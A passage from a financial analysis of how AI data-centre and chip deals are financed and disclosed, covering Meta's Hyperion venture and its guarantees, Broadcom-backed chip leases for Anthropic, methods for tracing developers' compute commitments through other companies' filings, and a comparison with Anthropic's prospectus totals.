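| Liability recorded for the guarantees | 0 |

Meta lists four components of its maximum exposure but gives amounts for only three, so the fourth has to be found by subtraction. The result, $3.3 billion still to pay, is plausible because adding Meta's $2.37 billion stake gives a total close to its $5.4 billion share of the cost.

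The disclosed sum excludes rent for any year after the fourth. If Meta renewed the four-year leases up to their 20-year limit at the initial rent, it would pay about $62 billion before discounting, five times the disclosed sum. But Meta has not published what it would pay on renewal.

### How the guarantee works

Four years of rent would not repay $27.3 billion of bonds. Lenders agreed to finance the deal because Meta also gave residual value guarantees, which are promises to cover the shortfall if a leased property is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantees set off a bidding war among lenders.

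If *T* is the agreed threshold on the day Meta leaves and *V* is the property's market value that day, and the other conditions of the guarantee are met, Meta owes:

max(0, *T* − *V*)

The thresholds total about $28 billion at the start and fall over time. Meta has not published the schedule, so this example assumes a hypothetical $24 billion after four years. If the campus is then worth $16 billion, leaving costs Meta $8 billion. Renewing for four more years at the initial rent costs $12.3 billion, and Meta keeps the use of the campus and a smaller guarantee. If the campus is worth only $11 billion, leaving costs $13 billion, more than staying. A fall in the market value of data centres therefore gives Meta a stronger reason to renew.

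Under US rules, a company that guarantees another party's debt generally records the guarantee at fair value from the start. A tenant's residual value guarantee is an exception. Gonzales and Drake explain that the tenant records a liability only for a payment that is "probable", and that Meta would pay only if it left and the property was worth less than the threshold. Accountants usually read "probable" as about 75% likely or more.

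Under a separate test, a tenant counts the rent for renewal years only if it is reasonably certain to stay. If Meta thought it had a 60% chance of renewing, that would be too low to count the renewal rent, and the 40% chance of leaving would be too low to count the guarantee. In the hypothetical case of the $16 billion campus, Meta would have to pay at least $8 billion whether it renewed or left, and its probability-weighted cost would be about $10.6 billion, but its accounts would include none of this.

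Gonzales and Drake accept that the guarantee may be worth close to nothing before Meta takes over the buildings. They object that, as long as renewal stays uncertain, Meta can later go for years without publishing a new estimate of what it might pay, even if the likely payment is growing. IFRS 16 is stricter. Once the lease starts, a tenant includes in its lease liability whatever it expects to pay under a residual value guarantee, even if the payment is not probable.

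### The dispute over Meta's accounting

Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal made the main case against Meta's accounting treatment in November 2025. As Wallstreetcn summarises it, the treatment needs three conflicting assumptions: that Meta does not control the venture's most important activities, that it may well leave after four years, and that it will probably not have to pay on the guarantee. A payment becomes more likely if Meta may well leave, but if the guarantee makes leaving too expensive, renewal becomes more certain and the later rent belongs in the liability.

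The assumptions about renewal and the guarantee are compatible, as the 60% example shows. They would conflict only if each test required a company to choose the likelier outcome, and neither does. Weil's complaint applies better to the rules, which let a tenant leave out both outcomes even though one of them must happen.

His objection to the claim about control is harder to answer. Meta builds and runs data centres, while Blue Owl is a financier. Meta manages the construction and the property, and according to Wallstreetcn it carries the risk of delays and cost overruns. Meta answers that the decisions that most affect the venture are about remarketing the campus, meaning finding new tenants or selling buildings, and that it does not have the power to make them.

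There is a serious argument behind this. The test concerns the venture's performance as a landlord, not the success of Meta's AI business. While Meta is the tenant, the lease largely fixes the venture's income. The uncertain part is how much the campus would sell or rent for without Meta, and Blue Owl controls the board that would decide on any sale or new lease. The IFRS example of unpaid bills follows the same reasoning.

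But if Meta stays for 20 years, nobody will remarket the campus during the leases, and most of the activity there will be work that Meta manages. Meta also bears much of the remarketing risk, because it owes another dollar for each dollar that the campus's value falls below the threshold. Meta clearly has the exposure that the consolidation test requires, so its accounting depends on the judgement about power.

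Meta's short lease may have a business reason. Bisnow quotes Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, who said that outside financing would give the company flexibility if its infrastructure needs changed. A four-year term lets Meta reconsider before it buys another generation of chips. Bisnow also quotes Paul Kedrosky, a venture investor, who thinks companies use these vehicles because they do not want credit rating agencies to look at their spending.

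The price of the bonds fits either account. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta's $27 billion bet* that the bonds had an A+ rating from one agency, S&P, but a yield closer to that of high-risk debt. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a bond-market trade magazine, argued that Meta paid more than it needed to and lacked the heavy debts that usually tempt companies into aggressive accounting. Meta may have accepted the extra cost because it values the right to leave or, if it always meant to stay, mainly for the accounting treatment.

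### What the auditor concluded

EY audited Meta's 2025 accounts and accepted them without qualification. It also listed the Hyperion decision as a critical audit matter, meaning a material question that required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement from the auditor. EY described the work as "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required" to identify which activities matter most and to assess whether Meta directs them.

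The Wall Street Journal, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, treated EY's critical audit matter as a red flag, and a rare one for a single transaction at a major client. IFR read it as a sign of a borderline call. McKenna disagreed. Auditing standards do not link critical audit matters to questionable accounting, and most of them mark subjects that are hard to audit, such as uncertain tax positions. She thought this one was informative because it was new and specific to one transaction. Her reading is better supported. EY found that the rules allow Meta's conclusion, which leaves open whether another company with the same contracts could have reached a different one.

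In December 2025 Ella Karafiat, an accounting fellow at the SEC, told a conference that AI data centres raise questions about who holds power over a vehicle during its life and about tenants' involvement in construction. Involvement in construction is a separate risk for Meta, because under the US lease standard a tenant that controls a building while it is being built counts as its owner for accounting purposes, whatever the result of the consolidation test.

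Consolidating the venture may not automatically add billions of dollars to Meta's debt, although McKenna assumes it would. The bonds are the debt of Beignet Investor, which owns Blue Owl's stake in the venture. If Meta consolidated the venture alone, it would add the campus to its assets and record Blue Owl's 80% as an outside owner's share. It would add the bonds to its own debt only if it also had to consolidate Beignet Investor.

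IFR doubted that other companies could copy the deal reliably, since a different auditor might refuse. Meta repeated it within months, announcing in July that the asset manager BlackRock would take 80% of a venture to own a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). The campus will cost about $14 billion, and $12.5 billion of debt will fund part of BlackRock's investment. The leases again last four years, with four extensions, and the guarantees start at about $13 billion. BlackRock had earlier bought more than $3 billion of the Hyperion bonds.

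### Vehicles that own chips

Chips lose value much faster than buildings, and the tenant of a vehicle that holds chips is often a young AI company. A supplier with better credit may therefore promise lenders that it will pay if the tenant does not, which is called a backstop.

The largest known case supplies Anthropic. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced in June that it had joined Broadcom, which designs chips, and Blackstone, another investment firm, to set up the AI XPV Platform, starting with a $35 billion transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how it works. The platform's equipment company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, already mounted in racks, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The debt comes in three layers:

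| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with $20 billion outstanding on those two layers and the racks sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing from the sale.

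The headline figure is an upper limit that the vehicle will reach gradually, if at all. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic's lease liability should grow in similar steps, because a tenant records a lease only when it receives the equipment.

Broadcom's quarterly report, which Hudson Labs quotes, describes the lease backstop, its five-year term and its $29 billion maximum, but refers to Anthropic only as "a customer". Broadcom evidently does not consolidate the vehicle, since it reports a backstop and not the debt. Meta's reasoning about Hyperion makes that treatment harder to justify. If the most important activity is deciding what to do with the assets after the tenant leaves, Broadcom seems to hold a good part of that power, and it bears most of the loss. The contracts may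 contain limits that settle the question, but they are not public.

Anthropic's data centres are held through a longer chain of vehicles. Epoch AI counts five sites, with 1,428 megawatts of capacity, where project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion. These companies lease the buildings to Fluidstack, a private cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google supports part of Fluidstack's obligations. At Lake Mariner in New York, for example, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a sum towards the debt. Anthropic is not a direct tenant at any of these sites, so a search for its name in the lease documents may find nothing.

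Companies account for these similar promises in different ways. Meta records nothing for its guarantee until payment is probable. Broadcom is not the tenant, so under the ordinary rule for guarantees it would record a fair value at the start. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for some of its backstops as credit derivatives, which companies revalue every quarter. The recorded amounts are therefore not comparable, and the maximum exposures are a better measure of the scale of the promises.

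xAI used a chip vehicle before it became part of a listed company. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was raising about $20 billion, up to $12.5 billion of it as debt, through a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia would invest as much as $2 billion. In January 2026 Apollo announced a smaller transaction. Its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, towards $5.4 billion of chips and equipment for lease to an xAI subsidiary. The $20 billion was a target for the fundraising as a whole, so the two figures should not be added.

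At that time xAI, Valor's fund and the lenders' vehicle were all private, and the public knew only what journalists found out and what Apollo chose to announce. Now that SpaceX is listed, it has to report material leases and commitments, including xAI's. The SEC also requires a listed company to describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, has long been a SpaceX director, so the related-party section of SpaceX's filings is another place to look for the vehicle.

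### How to find a vehicle

1. Search the company's annual and quarterly reports for "variable interest entity", "primary beneficiary", "maximum exposure to loss" and "residual value guarantee". Read the whole of the accounts, because the paragraph may be in an unexpected place. Meta describes Hyperion in its note on investments in private companies, not in its note on leases and commitments. Look also for data centre assets "held for sale". In March 2026 Meta had $1.48 billion of them, which it planned to contribute to a third party for joint development. It did not name the site, but the El Paso venture followed four months later.

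2. Compare successive reports. In its report for the quarter that ended in September 2025, Meta disclosed that the Hyperion guarantee covered the first 16 years of operations. The reports for December and March omit the 16 years, and a reader of the latest report alone would not know how long the promise lasts.

3. Follow the debt. The issuer's name is often unfamiliar, like Beignet Investor, and a private bond sale does not require a public prospectus. Credit rating agencies may publish a summary of the deal, though S&P was the only one to rate Hyperion's bonds. US mutual funds have to publish their holdings regularly, so the bonds can turn up there with their interest rate and maturity date.

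4. Search the filings of possible guarantors for "backstop", "guarantee" and "credit derivative". Suppliers and cloud companies are the likeliest. Besides Broadcom and Alphabet, Nvidia has reported $3.5 billion of guarantees for land, power and buildings, and Oracle has guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of a landlord's borrowing. The guarantor may leave out the tenant's name, so match the date, the amount and the length of the lease with press releases from the lenders.

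5. Check local records. County offices hold deeds and mortgages, which can reveal that a site has changed hands. Permits for backup generators name an operator, and applications to electricity regulators often name the customer, though it may be an obscure subsidiary. Entergy, the utility that will supply Hyperion, named its customer as Laidley LLC, a Meta company. Chips have no deed, but lenders who take them as security normally file a notice with a state government that names the borrower and describes the collateral.

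6. Enter each vehicle once. Hyperion's cost, bonds, initial rent and guarantee add up to almost $95 billion, for a campus that costs $27 billion. The bonds pay for the construction, the rent repays the bonds, and the guarantee covers what the rent does not. For the tenant's commitment, use the rent it has promised and list the guarantee separately as a conditional commitment. Meta's $12.31 billion of rent is probably already part of the $182.88 billion that it reported for all leases not yet commenced at the end of March 2026, so it should not be added to that total either.

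## Estimating a developer's commitments from other companies' filings

When a developer files nothing with the SEC, outsiders have to estimate its commitments from the filings of companies it deals with. Until Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, they had to use filings from companies that sold it computing capacity, owned its buildings, guaranteed its rent or held its shares. They still have to estimate OpenAI's commitments this way.

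### Searching for a company that does not file

EDGAR, the SEC's free public database, has a full-text search that covers filings since 2001. Cape Fear Advisors searched it for "Anthropic" and counted 999 filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic. Most were no help in estimating compute commitments because they were overwhelmingly lists of securities held by investment funds, along with fund prospectuses and notices of private share sales. News Corporation appeared in the results because its subsidiary HarperCollins belonged to a class action against Anthropic. Restricting the search to Forms 8-K, 10-Q, 10-K and S-1 removes most of the irrelevant filings and leaves those from companies that do business with the developer.

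| Who files | Where to look | What appeared about Anthropic by July 2026 | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Description of contracts; backlog | SpaceX: $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | The contract's full terms |
| Landlord | 8-K on a new lease | TeraWulf: 20 years, about 401 megawatts | The chips that will fill the building |
| Guarantor | Note on guarantees | Broadcom: up to $29 billion for "a customer" | Anthropic's name |
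| Large investor | Note on investments | Amazon: $8.0 billion of convertible notes | The size of Anthropic's purchases from Amazon |
| Investment fund | List of holdings | Destiny Tech100: a $134 million stake | Anything about compute |

SpaceX disclosed the most, because it was listing its shares and had to explain why it was renting out chips it had bought for its own models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the relevant passage of the filing on the day SpaceX published it. The two companies' agreements, made in May 2026, cover capacity at both of SpaceX's data-centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, with a reduced fee for the first two months.

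Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the contract's total at nearly $45 billion. Thirty-five months at the full price come to $43.75 billion, and the reduced fee for May and June 2026 accounts for the rest. In December 2026, 30 monthly payments totaling $37.5 billion remain, but Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice after paying about $3.75 billion. An estimate should list the $37.5 billion as a conditional commitment, with the $3.75 billion next to it.

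Press accounts of a filing often omit important details. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction published in June, attributed the whole monthly fee to Colossus 1 and its more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's filing also includes Colossus II, so dividing the fee by those 220,000 chips would overstate the price per chip. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* added a detail missing from the filing, reporting that Anthropic would use the capacity mainly for inference for Claude subscribers.

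TeraWulf's event report named Anthropic as the tenant of its campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. In a press release on the same day, TeraWulf (2026) valued the lease at about $19 billion, or $950 million a year, which is about $2.4 million per megawatt. Anthropic would have to obtain the chips separately. TeraWulf also expected "an investment-grade credit", meaning a stronger company, to back the rent, but did not name it. Google and Broadcom have both backed Anthropic's rent elsewhere, so their next notes on guarantees may show a matching increase.

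Press releases can also identify companies that filings leave anonymous. Broadcom's joint announcement with Apollo and Blackstone, for example, named the customer whose rent Broadcom guarantees. This doesn't work when a company withholds the name everywhere. Hut 8 announced a Texas lease worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years but described its tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

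Investors' filings are less useful for measuring compute, with one exception. Amazon's report for March 2026 describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, and expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares. If Anthropic draws on the facility, readers can infer that Amazon has delivered some capacity, though Amazon did not publish how much each milestone requires.

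Customer-concentration notes are another source. Under US accounting rules, a supplier that earns 10% or more of its revenue from one customer must disclose the amount but need not name the customer. SEC rules required the name in some cases until 2020, though Smalera described the requirement as current. CoreWeave voluntarily named Microsoft in its 2025 prospectus as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue.

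Because the test measures a customer against the supplier's total revenue, very large customers can fall below the threshold. Cape Fear Advisors cites leaked accounts that show OpenAI paid Microsoft nearly $17 billion in 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs. That was well under 10% of Microsoft's annual revenue, which was above $280 billion.

A note that lists no large customer still limits how much revenue any one customer could have provided. Oracle sells OpenAI much of its computing capacity and had revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Oracle reported that no customer reached 10% of revenue in any of the last three years. OpenAI therefore accounted for less than $6.74 billion of Oracle's revenue that year, whatever it has committed to spend later. Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in the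 current fiscal year, which would raise the 10% threshold to at least $9 billion. Its next annual report, due in June 2027, may be the first in which OpenAI crosses that threshold.

### Why the largest deals can be the least visible

TeraWulf had to describe its $19 billion Anthropic lease because the lease was worth about two and a half times the company's market value, which Hudson Labs listed as $7.5 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth about $4.1 trillion, and its cloud deal with Anthropic, for up to a million of Google's chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity, was reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. Cape Fear Advisors found that deal only as part of Google's total cloud backlog. Amazon's report described Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years only as an "amended commercial arrangement".

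Accounting rules add to the effect of size by requiring far more detail about an investment than about a customer. Amazon therefore disclosed that it had invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic and had a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares, but it did not disclose the larger amount that Anthropic had promised to pay it.

CoreWeave left its Anthropic deal out of its filings even though the deal's reported value of $6.8 billion was about 7% of its $98.8 billion backlog, so size does not explain every omission. Microsoft, by contrast, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or about $281 billion. It disclosed that share because investors were worried about its reliance on one customer.

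Putting these sources together gives the following picture of Anthropic in July 2026:

| Deal | Amount | How firm the figure was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years | Announced by the companies; no separate amount in Amazon's filings |
| SpaceX | Nearly $45 billion | Filed, but either side can end it |
| Chip vehicle backed by Broadcom | About $35 billion | The vehicle's debt, which is not the same as Anthropic's rent |
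| TeraWulf | About $19 billion | The landlord's own estimate |
| CoreWeave | $6.8 billion | Reported value of a deal announced in a press release |
| Google | Tens of billions | Reported; inside a total in Google's filings |

Without Google, the table adds up to about $206 billion, and Amazon accounts for nearly half of that. Adding Google's deal could count some chips twice, because the vehicle's chips are Google's and may be part of the same expansion. The estimate is about a quarter of the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz took from Anthropic's prospectus three months later, though Anthropic may have signed some of those contracts in between.

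### What a supplier's backlog measures

Remaining performance obligations, usually called backlog, are sales a supplier has contracted but not yet delivered. Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion at the end of August 2026, up $209 billion from a year earlier. The total included more than $30 billion of AI contracts signed that quarter.

Companies also estimate when backlog will become revenue, which helps show when the capacity will be delivered. Oracle expects to deliver about 13% of its total backlog, or about $86 billion, within 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). On its September earnings call, Oracle said it expected to deliver about half within 36 months, according to 龙's summary in *甲骨文电话会*. So roughly $330 billion of the promised computing would arrive after August 2029.

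A supplier's backlog can exceed what its customers still owe, because a prepayment reduces the customer's remaining commitment at once but reduces the backlog only when the supplier delivers the service. Oracle received $11.4 billion in customer prepayments in the August quarter. Backlog can also understate expected sales because, as with leases, a contract that either side can end without penalty counts only for its notice period. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would therefore add about $3.75 billion to SpaceX's backlog at any one time, even if Anthropic stays until 2029.

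### Announced and contracted sums

Press reports give both the size of Oracle's cloud contract with OpenAI and the customer's name, but the companies' own filings and statements do not give both. On 30 June 2025 Oracle filed an 8-K reporting a cloud contract that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, without naming the customer. investingLive's *OpenAI confirmed as Oracle’s US$30bn cloud client, fueling stock surge* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the partnership in July but not the amount. In September the Wall Street Journal reported a contract of about $300 billion over roughly five years. That is about $60 billion a year, twice the rate in the 8-K, so either OpenAI had added to the contract or the two figures describe different agreements.

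Cape Fear Advisors looked for the $300 billion figure in Oracle's filings and in public statements by Oracle and OpenAI, but did not find it. The firm thought the link to OpenAI was reasonable but classed the sum as an estimate. An Oracle statement dated 20 November 2026 confirms that the contract exists but does not establish its size. It refers to "our contract with OpenAI" and announces that Oracle has raised all the money needed to fulfil it.

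An unconfirmed figure can be mistaken for independent evidence when it reappears in a later estimate. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a critical analysis of Oracle's credit, estimated that about 45% of the $664 billion backlog depends on OpenAI. That is about $299 billion, almost exactly the newspaper's figure. If the percentage was derived from that figure, it adds no new support and doesn't subtract what OpenAI has used since the contract began.

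When a deal is described as "up to" some amount, the total usually includes options as well as commitments. Cerebras, a chip company, disclosed that OpenAI had committed to buy 750 megawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2028 and could choose to buy another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030. OpenAI has therefore committed to only three-eighths of what a headline could fairly call a deal for up to 2 gigawatts. According to the filing, the capacity is for inference, so this is one of the few filed contracts that can be left out of an estimate of training compute.

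Announced sums also change before the parties sign. In early June, Smalera described the Broadcom-backed chip financing as a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, but the final structure allowed up to $34.5 billion. An estimate should include the date and source of each sum, and the sum should be replaced when a filing gives a firmer figure.

### Counting one data centre once

The opposite danger is counting the same capacity more than once because it appears in several places. This can happen with OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which involves a chain of companies that Siegler described, quoting the technology news site The Information. Crusoe, a data centre developer, builds the campus and owns it with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases it for 15 years, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents those to OpenAI.

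Oracle and OpenAI have not published the rent or OpenAI's price for this site, so the example below assumes that OpenAI pays $14 billion a year for five years and that Oracle's annual rent is 10% of the campus's $15 billion development cost. The other figures come from 2025 reports. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* reported the two construction loans, of $7.1 billion and $2.3 billion, and DBTA's *Oracle Makes 40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* reported the order for about 400,000 chips.

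| Where the capacity appears | Who owes whom | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's contract | OpenAI owes Oracle | $70 billion (assumed) |
| Oracle's backlog | The same promise, reported by Oracle | $70 billion (assumed) |
| Oracle's lease | Oracle owes the landlord | $22.5 billion (assumed) |
| Landlord's loans | The landlord owes its banks | $9.4 billion |
| Chip order | Oracle owes Nvidia | $40 billion |
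| False total | | $211.9 billion |
| OpenAI's commitment | | $70 billion |

The false total is three times too high. Oracle uses OpenAI's payments to buy the chips and pay the rent, and the landlord uses the rent to repay the banks. Building the campus costs $55 billion, which is the $15 billion development plus $40 billion of chips. The loans are excluded because they pay for part of the $15 billion.

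Part of the lower rows is not a duplicate. If OpenAI's contract lasts five years and Oracle's lease lasts 15, Oracle owes $15 billion of rent for years that no customer has yet promised to pay for. OpenAI and Oracle would then have $85 billion of commitments between them, excluding overlap. Oracle warns in its risk factors that data centre leases typically do not match customer contracts in length or price.

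The same error is much larger when made across the whole company. OpenAI's reported $300 billion, Oracle's $664 billion backlog and its $288 billion of leases not yet commenced add up to $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI's commitment to Oracle is still $300 billion, if the newspaper is right, and the backlog already includes it. Landlords' debt can also be counted by mistake. Dubitsky refers to an $18 billion loan for a New Mexico campus as Oracle's, but it finances a landlord's buildings, which Oracle will pay for through rent.

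Combining figures from different dates can also cause double counting. By September 2026 Oracle had handed over six of Abilene's eight buildings, according to 龙. The lease on each building moves to Oracle's balance sheet when it starts, so adding the $260 billion in May's footnote to August's balance sheet would double-count the leases that started in between. All the figures in a total should therefore have the same date.

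Sometimes the chip order does belong in the developer's total. In its June 2026 results, Oracle disclosed that $75 billion of its large AI contracts were either prepaid or used hardware the customer supplies. If a developer buys its own chips and pays Oracle only to house and run them, it owes money to both Oracle and the chip maker, so the two sums should be added.

The same reasoning applies to 9fin's figure of $2.7 trillion for off-balance-sheet commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. 9fin left out backlog, which avoids the largest source of duplication, and each company owes its share. But Nvidia's supply commitments are orders for components of chips that it sells largely to the other six, so Microsoft's order for servers and Nvidia's order for the chips inside them can cover the same machines. Some of the companies also rent capacity to each other.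 The $2.7 trillion is therefore a fair measure of what they have promised to pay, but it overstates the computing they will get. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments would greatly increase the overlap, since much of that money goes to these seven companies.

### Where the method fails

Abilene is visible mainly because Oracle, a listed company, is the intermediary between Crusoe and OpenAI, which are both private. If OpenAI had rented the campus directly from Crusoe and bought its own chips, the public record might consist of press releases, local permits and an unnamed share of Nvidia's sales. Anthropic's use of Fluidstack, another private company, can be traced only because listed landlords and Google support the arrangement.

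State-backed buyers can be even harder to track. Humain, an AI company controlled by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, does not file with the SEC, and its owner does not depend on public shareholders for money. Nvidia and AMD would disclose sales to Humain separately only if they were large enough to be material, and would otherwise include them in regional totals. A government can also pay for a data centre from its own budget, so there may be no lender or bond investor whose filings mention it.

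In China, how much a developer discloses depends largely on whether it has listed its shares. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both train large language models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and published prospectuses with audited accounts. Zhipu disclosed that more than 70% of its research and development spending in the first half of 2025 went on computing services. MiniMax separately reported its spending on cloud computing for training, about $140 million in the first nine months of 2025. Google and Meta publish no equivalent figure. But both Chinese companies reported mostly past spending, and Hong Kong prospectuses often identify suppliers only by labels such as "Supplier A".

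DeepSeek has no listed shares and grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, that bought chips outright, so there is no prospectus and little outside lending to trace. Its suppliers' accounts are of little use either, since Nvidia would report such sales only within a total for China. However, DeepSeek has published a compute figure for a single model, which neither of the other two companies' prospectuses does. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 stated that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, excluding earlier research and experiments. A reader can use this figure to estimate the compute behind that model, but not what the company has committed to spend.

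## Checking the estimate against Anthropic's prospectus

In July 2026, the filings and press releases of other companies pointed to about $206 billion of computing commitments by Anthropic. In an amendment to its prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic reported a total of $900.9 billion, more than four times as much. Some of that gap comes from contracts Anthropic signed after July, and the rest is error in the outside estimate.

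### How the total grew

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 September | Over $180 billion | Sums in Anthropic's own announcements |
| 6 September | Up to $517 billion | Reporters' tally of announced and reported deals |
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Six partners in a leaked draft prospectus |
| 20 October | Up to $750 billion | A later leaked draft, including deals under negotiation |
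| 26 October | About $800 billion | Readers' own sum from the first public filing |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total, updated |

The first two totals have the same date, so new contracts cannot explain the $337 billion difference. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which excluded press reports, added up three announcements: more than $100 billion for Amazon, $50 billion for data centres with Fluidstack and $30 billion for Microsoft. Counting the SpaceX contract to the end of its term brought the sum to about $225 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* also drew on earlier reporting. Parekh's *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026) attributes more than $300 billion of that tally to Amazon and Google. Anthropic's announcements had valued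 Google's share only at "tens of billions of dollars".

Parekh also mentions a different $180 billion figure, which is easy to confuse with AllMind's. Anthropic had told investors about nine months earlier that it planned to spend that much on renting servers through 2029, whereas AllMind's figure is a sum of contracts.

The total in the leaked draft of late September almost exactly matches The Information's tally, but the two count different things. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, listed Google at $111.1 billion, Amazon at $110 billion, Microsoft at $31.4 billion, chip leases arranged through Broadcom at $161.2 billion, SpaceX's xAI at up to $84.5 billion and the chip maker AMD at more than $20 billion. These add up to $518.2 billion. The list leaves out Fluidstack, as well as Lambda and Nscale, two smaller cloud companies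 that The Information had included at about $80 billion.

About $150 billion of the $750 billion total was for deals that Anthropic was still negotiating, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says* (Dina, 2026). The comparable figure is therefore a little over $600 billion. Parekh lists up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda in this draft. Adding that to the total for Reuters' six partners gives $604 billion, so contracts from August account for nearly all the apparent growth since late September.

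The first public filing left the total blank, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so readers had to add it up themselves, and their totals differed widely. The lowest was in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. On the same day, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz reached $800 billion two days later. A week after the first filing, Anthropic published its own total, which covers purchase commitments and leases signed before and after 30 September.

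### New contracts and old ones

The $297 billion gap between $604 billion and $900.9 billion still needs explaining. More than half of it may come from old leases. As of 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Reuters' list included only the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases. The other $160 billion was probably for data centres and equipment that the leaked lists omitted.

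That allows a rough breakdown of the whole $721 billion rise since early September:

| Part of the rise | Amount | When Anthropic signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals in the leaked lists, beyond the announced $180 billion | $424 billion | Mostly by August; about $60 billion possibly in September |
| Leases missing from the leaked lists | Up to $160 billion | By 30 June |
| Higher minimums for Google and Microsoft | $24 billion | Probably in autumn |
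| Unidentified | $113 billion | Unknown |

The $60 billion in the first row combines the AMD deal with the increase in the SpaceX contract from nearly $45 billion to $84.5 billion. If that amount and the unidentified $113 billion were all new contracts, the total for new contracts would be about $197 billion, or 27% of the rise. If none of it were, the share would be about 3%. Either way, most of the increase came from contracts that already existed.

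This breakdown may include some deals twice, because some cloud contracts count as leases. A deal with Google or AMD could be in both the $321.4 billion and Reuters' list. Any overlap would shrink the second row and enlarge the unidentified one.

The unidentified $113 billion is close in size to the deals that Anthropic was negotiating on 20 October, and it might be those deals after they were signed. But the amended filing also describes further Google chip capacity, not included in the table of obligations, that Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. The October negotiations could have been for that capacity instead, and the public accounts of the filing do not show which it was.

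Comparing Anthropic's confidential drafts could give a better answer, because a contract that appears in the June draft cannot be an October deal. SEC procedures required Anthropic to publish the drafts at least 15 days before it began marketing the shares to investors.

### Where the outside estimates went wrong

Comparing the suppliers one by one gives a fairer test of the methods than comparing totals.

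| Supplier | Best public figure before the leaks | Figure in Anthropic's drafts or filings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $84.5 billion |
| Broadcom chip leases | About $35 billion | $161.2 billion |
| Google | "Tens of billions" | $121.3 billion |

The Amazon estimate was good because the companies had announced a number, while the Google estimate was poor because neither company had published one. The Broadcom figure covered only the debt of a single vehicle, and outsiders could not see leases that had not yet been publicly financed. The SpaceX estimate used the right contract, but Anthropic later signed a second one.

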